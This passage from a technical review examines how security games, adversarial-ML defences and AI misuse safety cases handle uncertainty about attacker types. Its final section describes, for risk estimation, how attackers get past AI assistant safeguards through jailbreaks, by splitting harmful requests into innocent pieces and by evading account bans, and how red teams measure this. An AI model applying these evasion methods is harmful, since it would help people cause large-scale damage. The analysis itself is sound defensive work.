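Sampling works better with more types, but older solvers are too slow to handle many. With five actions per player and 50 types, DOBSS, the solver behind the airport's schedules, couldn't solve a game within an hour. *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) introduced HUNTER, which solved such games in 17.7 seconds on average. With 200 types, HUNTER took about 19 minutes and examined around 5,300 partial combinations of responses, in a tree with more than 10¹³⁹ complete combinations.

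HUNTER also uses branch and bound. It fixes the response of one attacker type at a time, and at each step solves a linear program that gives an upper limit on the payoff of any plan consistent with the responses fixed so far.

Yin and Tambe give an example with one guard, two targets and two attacker types, which have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. The best plan covers target 1 two-thirds of the time and scores about 0.507. No plan that leads type 2 to attack target 1 can score above 0.5, so HUNTER can discard all such plans.

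The example also shows that a small error in the prior can erase a Bayesian plan's advantage. The plan that is best under the assumed prior, which gives type 2 a probability of 16 per cent, scores 2/3 − w when the true probability is w. Covering the targets equally scores 0.5 whatever w is, so it is better once w exceeds 16.7 per cent, less than one percentage point above the assumed value. Against type 2 alone, the Bayesian plan scores −1/3.

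To handle continuous uncertainty, HUNTER draws S random versions of the game and treats each as an attacker type with probability 1/S. The versions can differ in payoffs and in how accurately the guards follow the plan and the attacker observes it. Yin and Tambe compared HUNTER with two worst-case methods, BRASS and RECON, on 30 random games with errors of up to ten percentage points in execution and observation. With 100 samples, HUNTER beat both in every game. Its average payoff was about −4.3, compared with −5.2 for BRASS and −5.1 for RECON.

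The comparison favours HUNTER because the researchers scored the plans by their average payoff, while RECON is designed to improve the worst outcome. HUNTER also sampled from the true distribution of errors, which a real defender would have to guess.

The defender's best plan can depend on how far off she thinks her estimate might be. In the game where d is worth about 2 to the attacker, if she thinks every value from 1.5 to 2.5 is equally likely, she should play a with probability 0.6. If she thinks every value from 1 to 3 is equally likely, she should play a with probability 0.5. An expert who says "about 2" therefore also has to say how far off that figure might be, and may have no more evidence for the range than for the figure itself.

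### Intervals and regret

A defender can avoid choosing the shape of a distribution by giving only the lowest and highest value of each payoff. She then chooses the plan that does best if the true values are as bad for her as possible. BRASS, which its designers created for attackers who make mistakes, can do this approximately:

> Choose x to maximise the defender's lowest payoff from any action whose value to the attacker is within ε of his best action.

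Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that ε can represent uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs. If each payoff lies within ε/2 of its estimate, the action he actually prefers must be among those BRASS considers. Interval methods can also be much faster than Bayesian ones because they don't have to track a separate response for every type.

In the tests on five targets, BRASS did almost as well as the methods that used the full distributions. But the researchers tried five values of ε from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best. The results varied widely between values, and the best value depended on how uncertain the payoffs were. The researchers could check each value against simulated attackers, while a police force would have to choose ε without knowing how well it worked.

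Worst-case planning can also focus on situations where the defender would do badly whatever she did. Minimax regret compares each loss with the loss she could have achieved if she had known who was coming:

> Choose x to minimise the largest value, over all types θ, of L(θ, x) − [the lowest loss any plan achieves against θ].

In the example with the group and the opportunist, the defender's lowest possible losses are 2.25 against the group and 0.75 against the opportunist. The worst-case plan has no regret against the group but a regret of 1.5 against the opportunist. The plan x = 1/4 has a regret of 4.5 against the group. The best compromise is x = 5/8, where her losses are 3.375 against the group and 1.875 against the opportunist, so her regret is 1.125 in either case.

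This plan seems reasonable, and it uses neither a prior nor ε. But it depends on which other plans are available, even ones she would never choose, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose she could replace the patrol with a specialist squad that costs 1 to hire and always stops the group but never stops the opportunist, who would then do 3 damage. Her total loss would be 1 against the group and 4 against the opportunist. The squad's regret against the opportunist is 3.25, so she rejects it. But having the option lowers the best achievable loss against the group from 2.25 to 1, which moves the minimax regret plan for the patrol from x = 0.625 to about 0.73.

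### Sets of priors

If the defender has some idea of the type probabilities but doesn't trust exact figures, she can use a set of priors. She treats every prior in the set as possible and prepares for the worst of them, an approach known as distributionally robust optimisation:

> Choose x to minimise the largest expected loss under any prior in the set.

A set containing only one prior gives the Bayesian plan, and a set containing every possible prior gives the worst-case plan. A set between these extremes lets the defender use what she knows without relying on it completely.

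In the example, the group does at least as much damage as the opportunist under every plan, so the worst prior is always the one with the highest p. A defender who thinks that p is between 10 and 20 per cent will choose x = 1/4, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 1.95 if p is in that range. If she widens the range to between 10 and 30 per cent, she will choose x = 3/4, and the guaranteed maximum rises to 2.25. The lower end of the range has no effect, and the choice of x depends only on whether the upper end is above or below 25 per cent.

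Records of past attacks can help set the range. Suppose the group carried out 20 of the last 100 attacks. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 per cent, so the defender should use x = 3/4. If it carried out 80 of the last 400, the interval narrows to between 16 and 24 per cent, and she can use x = 1/4. But a 99 per cent interval for the same 400 attacks reaches 25.2 per cent, so she should then use x = 3/4. She has to choose the confidence level by judgement, and without data she has to choose the whole range that way.

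She can also avoid a hard boundary by allowing any prior but giving less weight to those far from her best estimate. Convex risk measures do this. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, uses an example called entropic utility, which can be written in terms of losses as:

> Adjusted loss = the largest value, over all probabilities q, of [the expected loss under q − (1/r) × the sum of q(k) × ln(q(k)/p(k))].

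The index k runs over the possible situations, p is the original distribution, and q is an alternative. The subtracted sum is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from it. The parameter r measures caution, since a larger r reduces the penalty on pessimistic alternatives. The formula simplifies to (1/r) × ln[the sum of p(k) × exp(r × the loss in situation k)].

In the example at p = 0.2, this makes the patrol change gradually instead of jumping. The defender keeps x = 1/4 until r is about 0.05, then moves to x = 0.51 at r = 0.1 and x = 0.73 at r = 1. As r increases further, she approaches the worst-case plan. The original prior still matters, but how much depends on r, which has no natural value. The value needed also depends on the units, so a defender who switches from measuring losses in millions of dollars to thousands has to divide r by 1,000 to keep the same plan.

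Sinha applies the measure to uncertainty about the environment rather than about who will attack, and lets both sides be cautious. The attacker may then prefer to randomise, because spreading his attacks protects him against bad luck. This makes even an approximately optimal plan NP-hard to find. In tests with 40 to 400 targets, a gradient method found plans about as good as those a commercial solver found using an exact formulation. The gradient method was much faster on small and medium games, but on the largest ones both reached the one-hour limit.

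Sinha also used 1,592 GPS positions from elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, recorded between 2003 and 2007 and grouped into ten areas. The share of positions in each area gave the probability of finding elephants there. More cautious poachers spread their attacks over more areas, so the best plan concentrated patrols where elephants were most common.

Sinha computed the plans from the first 70 per cent of the positions and tested them on the rest. Cautious plans did at least about as well as plans that ignored risk. They gained most when each of the two patrols could visit only one area and the poachers were very cautious, and they gained almost nothing when patrols could visit several areas. This test is better than most tests of these methods because the prior came from real animals and the test positions came from a later period. The poachers were still simulated, though, and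 the elephants' movements can't show which kinds of poacher are common.

### Quantal plans as insurance

A defender might also be wrong about how attackers make decisions. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) suggest insuring against several such errors by planning for quantal response, in which attackers usually but not always choose the better option. Their defender protects a computer network by placing a decoy on one machine at random. The attacker knows the probabilities and chooses a machine to attack. The researchers built networks of 8 and 16 machines with real security flaws and calculated the payoffs from two versions of a public severity score.

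They first tested what happens when the defender misjudges λ, the attacker's reliability. They computed quantal plans for six values of λ from 0.5 to 50 and tested each plan against attackers at each of those values, on two networks and under two scoring systems. The quantal plan did better than the standard plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 144 comparisons.

In the game that Rahman and colleagues studied most closely, which had 16 machines and the newer scores, the quantal plans scored between 0.03 and 0.49 higher than the standard plan's −77.4 or so, an improvement of less than 1 per cent. They also report gains of 46 to 175 per cent, but those come from a separate test in which they changed the game's parameters 25 times and rescaled the payoffs each time. They acknowledge that the absolute margins are modest and emphasise that the quantal plan won consistently.

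The advantage comes mostly from ties. The standard plan makes several machines equally attractive and relies on the usual rule about ties. An attacker who makes even occasional random errors will divide his attacks equally among them. The standard calculation therefore overstates the defender's payoff by:

> [her highest payoff from any of the tied targets] − [her average payoff from all the tied targets].

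In the main game this difference is only about half a point. On the same network with the older scores, nine machines were tied, and the defender's payoffs from them ranged from −63.1 to −91.7. The standard plan's predicted payoff was −63.1, but its actual payoff was about −80. A defender who reported the prediction would have been wrong by about 17 points, even though she had every payoff in the game right.

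Rahman and colleagues then kept one quantal plan, for λ = 2, and tested it against 18 attackers, some of whom didn't follow the quantal formula. It beat the standard plan against 12 of them, including attackers with bell-shaped errors and one who broke ties in the way that hurt the defender most. The two plans did about equally well against two others. The quantal plan did slightly worse, by between 0.12 and 0.24, against the remaining four, who either stuck to a single best target apart from occasional completely random choices or assumed that the defender had spread her decoys evenly.

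Averaging over the six values of λ with equal weights produced essentially the same plan as preparing for the worst of the six. Both plans averaged −77.22, compared with −77.25 for the λ = 2 plan. So in this game it hardly mattered which prior over λ the defender used, or whether she used one at all. This is encouraging, but both networks come from the same eight flaws, and other games may have more varied ties.

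They also found that a perfectly rational attacker isn't always the worst case for the defender. On the smaller network with the newer scores, the defender's best payoff was −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker but −51.19 against one with λ = 0.5. A perfectly rational attacker is predictable, so the defender can steer him towards the targets where his attack does least harm. This works less well on an attacker who is moderately irrational.

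The defender still has to choose λ. Rahman and colleagues recommend 5 as a default and mention that experiments with people usually find values between 0.5 and 2. Because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, those values may not carry over to a network where payoffs run to about 100. Every attacker in the tests wanted the same things, so the results provide no evidence about what happens when the defender assumes the wrong mix of attacker types.

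### Attackers missing from the list

None of these methods helps much against the saboteur if nobody has thought of him. A set of priors over two types gives a third type no probability, and an interval around the group's payoffs doesn't cover an attacker who does 20 damage at B. The table gives the losses under several plans for the two-target example, all computed without the saboteur.

| Plan | Probability of covering A | Loss to the group | Loss to the opportunist | Loss to the unlisted saboteur |
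|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, p = 0.2 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| Entropic, p = 0.2 and r = 0.1 | 0.51 | 4.41 | 1.53 | 10.2 |
| Minimax regret | 0.625 | 3.38 | 1.88 | 12.5 |
| Worst-case, or p between 10 and 30 per cent | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 15.0 |

In this example, plans that protect better against the group lose more to the saboteur. If the missing type did his damage at A instead, those plans would lose less. Being more cautious about the listed types therefore can't substitute for finding the missing ones.

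The defender could add a catch-all type to represent attackers she hasn't imagined, but she would have to invent his payoffs. If she assumes he does 10 damage at B and none at A, the worst-case plan covers A 47 per cent of the time. Coverage of A falls to 31 per cent if she assumes 20 damage at B, and to 18 per cent if she assumes 40.

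## Machine-learning defences built on attacker types

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example by identifying the digit in a scan of a handwritten cheque. An attacker can often make it choose the wrong label by altering the picture so slightly that nobody would notice. From 2017, researchers proposed defending classifiers with randomness, much as the police defended terminals in Los Angeles. The defender keeps several classifiers and chooses one at random for each picture.

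### Choosing a classifier at random

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) models this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game with two types of user. An ordinary user can only submit a picture. An attacker can choose among several alterations to the picture, each tuned to fool one of the networks. He knows all the networks and, as usual, the switching probabilities.

The researchers could measure the payoffs on test images rather than guess them. The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that each of three networks labelled correctly.

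| Network | Unaltered pictures | Alteration tuned to network 1 | Tuned to network 2 | Tuned to network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 99.1 | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| 2 (multilayer perceptron) | 98.3 | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| 3 (recurrent) | 98.7 | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |

Let α be the prior probability that a picture comes from an attacker, and x(n) the probability of using network n. C(n) is the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, and R(n, u) its accuracy under attack u. Sengupta and colleagues used the same kind of program as DOBSS, the airport solver. Since the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, it reduces to a simpler one:

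> Maximise α × v + (1 − α) × [sum over n of x(n) × C(n)], subject to:
>
> 1. For every attack u on the list, v ≤ sum over n of x(n) × R(n, u).
> 2. The x(n) add up to 1, and none is negative.

Here v is the accuracy under the most damaging attack on the list. If every picture comes from an attacker, the best plan uses the three networks with probabilities of 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665. About 29 per cent of pictures then get the right label, whichever attack the attacker picks. The figure is 11.6 per cent for the best single network and 24.5 per cent for a uniformly random choice of network.

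The prior determines how much accuracy for ordinary users the defender should give up for robustness to attack, but for these digits it has little effect on the best plan. Under the published payoffs, the defender should use network 1 alone if α is below about 1.6 per cent, and a mixture of networks 1 and 3 if it is between 1.6 and 6 per cent. For any α above 6 per cent, the three-network plan is best, and it lowers accuracy for ordinary users by only 0.3 percentage points. The plan's overall accuracy still falls sharply as α rises, from 92 per cent if a tenth of pictures come from attackers to 64 per cent if half do.

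Sengupta and colleagues plotted results for every value of α from 0 to 1 instead of estimating it, and also described α as the relative importance of the two types. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it makes α more than a frequency. Suppose 1 per cent of pictures come from attackers, and misreading one of those is 50 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. The attacker's weight is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34 per cent. A bank could check the 1 per cent by counting altered cheques, but the 50 is a judgement about harm.

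With six networks that recognise objects in photographs, improving accuracy on altered pictures meant losing more accuracy on ordinary ones. The best plan against attackers alone got 42 per cent of altered pictures right, compared with 22 per cent for the best single network, but would lower accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.5 to about 91.7 per cent. These were large improvements in 2017, but a classifier that gets most altered pictures wrong is not safe to rely on.

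### Small classifiers on cheap devices

*EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to devices such as security cameras, which are too small to run a large network. Each device holds one small classifier, and a central controller picks a device at random to label each picture. The types are again ordinary users and attackers. This attacker can't inspect the classifiers, so he uses one of five networks of his own to design alterations to a picture, hoping they will also fool the devices' classifiers. His actions in the game are the five choices of network.

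Switching helps only if the classifiers fail on different pictures. Qian and colleagues therefore trained the small classifiers together, with a penalty for sharing weaknesses. Under one attack method, accuracy was 27 per cent without the penalty and 56 per cent with a strong one.

They varied the share of altered pictures from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, but always told the controller the true share. The experiment therefore shows how the plan should change with the prior, but doesn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. Their payoffs for one attack method allow a rough estimate of that effect. A controller that wrongly expected no attackers would always use the classifier that is most accurate on ordinary pictures, which gets 26 per cent right under the most damaging listed attack. Their plan for attackers alone gets about 41 per cent. If the controller used that plan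 when there were no attackers, accuracy would fall only from 69 to 65 per cent, so expecting too many attackers loses less accuracy than expecting too few.

Qian and colleagues also claim that their system is about 15 per cent more accurate than any single classifier, whatever the share of attackers. This can't be true when there are no attackers, because the controller then uses a single classifier. An advantage is more believable when there are attackers, but it holds only for attackers who use one of the five networks.

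### Attacks on the whole mixture

Both games leave out an attacker who looks for one alteration that fools several classifiers at once. Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and each alteration on the list fools exactly one of them. If she chooses between them with a fair coin, she classifies half of the altered pictures correctly. If the attacker finds a third alteration that fools both, she gets none of those pictures right, whatever probabilities she uses.

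*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised this objection to choosing randomly among three to six known models, as MTDeep does. It proposed generating new models on each device and combining their answers, which also makes it possible to detect an attack.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the problem actually occurred in a later defence of the same kind. The defence's designers had trained two classifiers to complement each other and picked one at random for each picture. In their tests, it was about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single classifier with adversarial training (training on altered pictures with the correct labels).

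The attack in those tests looked for alterations that raised the classifiers' average error. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for simple linear classifiers, this kind of search can produce a compromise between the two classifiers that fools neither, even when the attacker could easily have fooled either one. They designed an attack that considers the classifiers in turn and checks each change against the whole mixture. Under this attack, the random mixture did worse than the single classifier on all five network designs in their main comparison.

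This is strong evidence that a weak attack inflated the earlier robustness figures. Dbouk and Shanbhag didn't test MTDeep or EI-MTD, so their results don't show how far those systems' figures would fall. But the attacks in both games were built against one network at a time, an even weaker test than the one that misled the designers of the later defence.

Randomising sometimes helps, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a random mixture to do so, along with an efficient way to find the best probabilities. But tests on other software were discouraging too. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) examined several defences that detect malicious programs with a changing set of models. Attackers who started with little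 information could evade these defences at high rates. They could also work out how a defence produced its answers and, in some cases, its important settings, so the Stackelberg assumption that attackers can learn the plan seems right here.

### Dividing a search for software flaws

Mishra's *VCAO* (2026) uses the game to decide where to look for security flaws in an operating system. Language models have become good at finding such flaws, and Mishra argues that the harder problem is now choosing which code to examine and with which tool. In the proposed system, a language model divides a fixed budget among parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The attacker then picks the path through the code that suits him best, such as one from a system call to full control of the machine.

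The attacker types are APTs (advanced persistent threats, typically state-backed groups), opportunists and insiders. They differ in what they gain from each piece of code and how much damage they can do there. The solver is adapted from DOBSS.

The system uses two priors. The first gives the probability that each piece of code contains each kind of flaw. Mishra bases it on standard severity scores and past defects, and the system updates it whenever a tool raises an alarm or finds nothing. The second gives the probabilities of the three attacker types. It appears in the equations only as a symbol, and Mishra gives no values or source for it.

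Mishra tested the system by replaying 847 publicly catalogued flaws from 2019 to 2025 on older versions of the kernel.

| Method | Hours to first confirmed flaw | Severity of flaws found per unit of budget | False alarms reaching human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-input testing only | 8.4 | 0.42 | 31.4% |
| Automated code analysis only | 9.7 | 0.59 | 47.3% |
| Several AI agents, no game | 5.1 | 0.81 | 24.6% |
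| Full system | 3.2 | 1.13 | 15.1% |

Replacing the game with a standard learning rule lowered the severity score by 21 per cent, and freezing the beliefs about the code lowered it by 31 per cent. So the system's method of dividing the budget seems useful, though a language model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, which would make them easier to find.

The test provides no evidence about the attacker types. Mishra removed six components one at a time but never varied the types or their probabilities. The severity score also counts a flaw equally whoever might exploit it, so a badly wrong prior might not lower the score. Mishra reports that the method reduces the attacker's payoff more than rival methods do. That figure should depend on the types, but it comes from the same model. The algorithm updates the type probabilities from observed attacks, but the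 test replays old flaws, so it has no attackers to observe.

Running the solver with several priors, as Pita and colleagues did for the airport, would show how much the budget depends on these three missing numbers.

### Updating the belief after each detection

A virtual power plant is a fleet of small energy devices, such as home batteries and solar panels, that one company controls together. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that learns about the attacker as it runs. The operator makes small secret changes to the power output of some devices and checks whether the expected voltage changes appear at others. If they don't, someone may be tampering with the measurements or commands.

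The attacker's type is a profile that includes his method, aggressiveness and stealth. The operator starts with a belief about which profile the attacker fits and revises it after each round of detections. A Stackelberg model uses this belief to calculate a suggested size for the next secret changes, and a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, adjusts that size.

Algikar and colleagues simulated the attackers, so they could compare the operator's belief about the attacker with the truth. No other system in this section offers that comparison. On a small electricity network, the belief converged towards the true method of attack. On a larger network with changing attackers, the estimate of aggressiveness was too low but rose and fell with the true value. The test was fairly easy, though, because the simulated attackers followed the same formula that the operator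 used to describe them.

It is less clear that the belief improved the defence. Algikar and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, with and without guidance from the game. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on how well it identified the attack method, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| Network and condition | TD3 alone | TD3 with game | PPO alone | PPO with game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
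| Small, changing attackers | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Small, rewired network | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Small, both | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Large, changing attackers | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Large, rewired network | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Large, both | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The game raised TD3's score and lowered PPO's in all six conditions. Algikar and colleagues conclude that their method consistently beats reinforcement learning alone, but this is true only of the TD3 version. Scores varied a lot between runs, so PPO's lower scores may be noise.

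### Attacks missing from the list

In all four systems, the attacker chooses from a list that the designers wrote. Sengupta and colleagues limit their guarantee to "known" attacks. Mishra's attacker can use only listed kinds of flaw, and the program drops attack paths that look unpromising. Algikar and colleagues cover false measurements, altered commands and blocked messages. They leave coordinated attacks and attempts to cancel the secret signal to future work.

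An attacker with a new method is technically a new type, like the saboteur whom the defender forgot to list. But a classifier's defender could have this problem even with a perfect count of attackers. If attackers supply 10 per cent of the pictures both this year and next, α is correct in both years, even if the attackers have switched to a method that fools every network.

In the program for MTDeep, each attack on the list adds a constraint on v. Leaving an attack out removes a constraint, which can raise the best value of v but never lower it. The computed accuracy under attack is therefore the most the defender can hope for against an attacker who may know other methods, although it looks like a guaranteed minimum.

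Sengupta and colleagues' data show how large the gap can be. They gave the three digit-recognition networks adversarial training, then added a newer and slower attack to the original three. By the published payoffs, the best plan for a defender who considered only the original three would have used network 1 for 69 per cent of pictures and network 3 for the rest, with an accuracy of at least 94.7 per cent under any of those attacks. Under the newer attack, accuracy would have fallen to 73.8 per cent. Using network 1 alone would have given 80 per cent, so optimising against the incomplete list would have made her worse off.

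With the newer attack on the list, the best plan mixes networks 1 and 2 and gets 84 per cent right. Sengupta and colleagues report an error rate of about 24 per cent for their mixture. That is close to what equal probabilities would give, so they may have confused the equal mixture with the best one. They tested the newer attack on only 20 pictures, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Incomplete lists matter less at an airport checkpoint, where the police can list all five roads that an attacker in a car could use. A picture has thousands of pixels, and nobody can list every way of altering them. Some defences therefore set a size limit instead of using a list. Randomised smoothing, which Dbouk and Shanbhag mention, adds random noise to the picture and comes with a proof that covers every alteration below a certain size. The proof needs no prior over attackers, but it doesn't cover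 larger alterations.

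## Failure probabilities for AI systems open to misuse

An AI assistant can fail even when its answer is correct, if the user is trying to break into a company's network or make a pathogen. Developers therefore train assistants to refuse harmful requests, run filters over what users send and receive, and ban suspicious accounts. These safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone deciding whether to release an assistant needs some idea of how often.

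A probabilistic specification requires a system to fail with probability no higher than a stated bound, under a stated distribution of conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an ambitious way to support the claim that a system meets such a requirement. The developer writes a safety specification, which is a property the system should have, and a world model, which describes the system's surroundings mathematically. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The world model should cover every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

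The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If anyone can use the system, the world model has to include the people who will try to misuse it, so it needs a prior over attacker types or a substitute for one.

### One number from three attacker types

Let p(θ) be the share of misuse attempts that come from type θ, and let s(θ, x) be the chance that such an attempt succeeds when the attacker makes his best response to the safeguards x. Then:

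> Failure probability under safeguards x = the sum, over all types θ, of p(θ) × s(θ, x).

The success rate should be that of the attacker's best method. Suppose a skilled attacker succeeds once in 2,500 attempts with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) and once in 1,000 by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. He will split his requests, so his success rate is 1 in 1,000. If the developer then reduces the success rate of splitting to 1 in 10,000, the attacker will switch to jailbreaks, and his rate will fall only to 1 in 2,500. As with the image classifiers, testing a fixed list of methods gives a rate that is too low if the best method isn't on the list.

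Here is an invented example with three types.

| Attacker type | Share of attempts | Success rate | Contribution to failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 98.9% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Skilled | 1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Expert | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The total failure probability is about 0.0005, and experts account for 96 per cent of it, although they make only one attempt in a thousand. If experts actually make one attempt in 10,000, and novices make up the difference, the total falls to about 0.00007. With the same safeguards, a developer who had promised to stay below 0.0001 would have broken the promise in the first case and kept it in the second.

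It would be hard to tell which case is true. A sample of 1,000 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of including no experts if their share is 0.1 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if it is 0.01 per cent. Experts are also harder to detect, just as well-hidden snares are harder for park rangers to find. If the developer spots half of everyone else's attempts but only 5 per cent of the experts', a true share of 0.1 per cent will look like 0.01 per cent in the records.

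The failure probability per attempt can also fall without the system becoming any safer, because more people make attempts that rarely succeed. With 10,000 attempts a year, the first case gives about 5.2 expected successes. If novices make another 10,000 attempts, the failure probability roughly halves, but expected successes rise slightly, to 5.3. It's therefore usually better to estimate successes or damage per year, which requires the number of attempts by each type, not just their shares.

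Finally, some of these successes would have happened without the AI system. If nine out of ten successful experts could have done the same damage on their own, the experts' contribution to the added risk is 0.00005 instead of 0.0005.

### A safety case built around novices

A British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

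The safety case models only one type of attacker, the novice, who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safety case covers all other attackers with a separate claim that helping novices is the only way the assistant could push risk above the threshold. The evidence for this claim is expert judgement about tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The claim may be reasonable for a model that knows less than a specialist, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve.

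The novices do differ in how long they are willing to keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues represent this with a probability distribution. In effect it is a prior over types, with each type defined by its patience. The expected harm per year is then:

> a × D × [the average, over novices, of p(t)].

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each successful attempt, t is the time a novice spends, and p(t) is the novice's chance of success after that time. The developer calculates the harm with the protected assistant and again without any assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

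Safeguards reduce p(t) by wasting the attacker's time. Suppose a novice could make Q useful requests a day with an unprotected assistant, so r requests would take him r/Q days. If he also needs E(r) days to get round the safeguards, he reaches the same chance of success later:

> p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards.

For example, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and each needs answers to 40 requests to have a 10 per cent chance of success. Without safeguards, a novice gets two answers a day and finishes in 20 days. If 30 per cent of novices would keep going that long, the expected number of successes is three a year. If getting round the safeguards takes another 60 days, only novices willing to spend 80 days have a chance. The expected number then falls to 0.2 a year if 2 per cent of novices are that persistent, but only to 0.6 if 6 per cent are.

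The 60 days would come from a red team that the developer pays to attack its system. The number of attempts, the damage and the novices' patience would come from a survey of specialists in the threat. So the developer can measure how much time the safeguards add, but has to rely on the specialists' opinions about how many people would keep trying that long.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team better than the attackers it stands in for. The developer hires contractors with a record of beating safeguards, pays them bonuses for raising the estimated risk, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The contractors can tackle the harmful requests in any order, although a real attacker would need some answers before others. During the main test, the developer doesn't ban their accounts, but tells them when it would have and adds a time penalty. A second team works out the length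 of that penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

This approach works well for novices because the developer can hire people who are clearly more capable. For the other inputs, the specialists have to choose deliberately high numbers, since no test shows whether, for example, 100 attempts a year is too few. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms and needless burdens on developers. They deal with uncertainty mainly through cautious choices, so a reader of such a safety case would see an upper limit on the risk but not how far below it the true risk probably lies.

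### Five levels of hacker

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider range of attackers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their project, led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, uses five levels of attacker, from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). They combine these with targets and methods to produce nine scenarios, such as phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks on small companies and espionage by states. For each scenario, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

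As in the bioterrorism event tree, an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has six steps and each works 70 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If AI raises each step to 80 per cent, the attack succeeds 26 per cent of the time. A modest amount of help from AI, or a modest error in the estimate for each step, can therefore more than double the calculated chance of success.

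To estimate damage without AI, the researchers used published data on cybercrime, mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI, and asked a specialist to review each scenario. To estimate how AI would change each number, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert estimated the effects of AI systems able to solve progressively harder test problems, discussed the results with the others and then revised their estimates. This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.

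The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. The disagreement still makes it harder to set a prior over attacker types, because the prior describes the number of attackers of each type.

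For the other eight scenarios, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) played five experts with different backgrounds, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Oddly, the language model estimated that current AI would *reduce* the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to narrow ranges, which lowered the average by leaving out the rare, very costly attacks included in the original estimates.

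Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards. These models therefore don't use red-team results. Murray and colleagues suggest that, once safeguards improve, modelers multiply by the probability that an attacker gets access. That probability could come from something like the red-team exercise in the safety case, but it would have to differ between hobbyists and states.

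The results are whole distributions of possible damage, produced by drawing thousands of values from the experts' ranges. These are more informative than a single upper limit, but the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also describe data on the number of attackers as sparse, because criminals don't publish accounts of their failures.

Like the bioterrorism assessment of 2006, these models rely on experts to supply the attackers' decisions. If small companies improved their defences, the model therefore wouldn't show ransomware gangs moving to larger ones, and more data wouldn't solve this problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled how defenders might adapt.

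### Putting a price on public access

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation to compare the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. They also have five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states. They call their figures for attack volumes, success rates and the division of harm between tiers "author-calibrated priors", meaning they chose the numbers themselves, drawing on published evidence where it existed.

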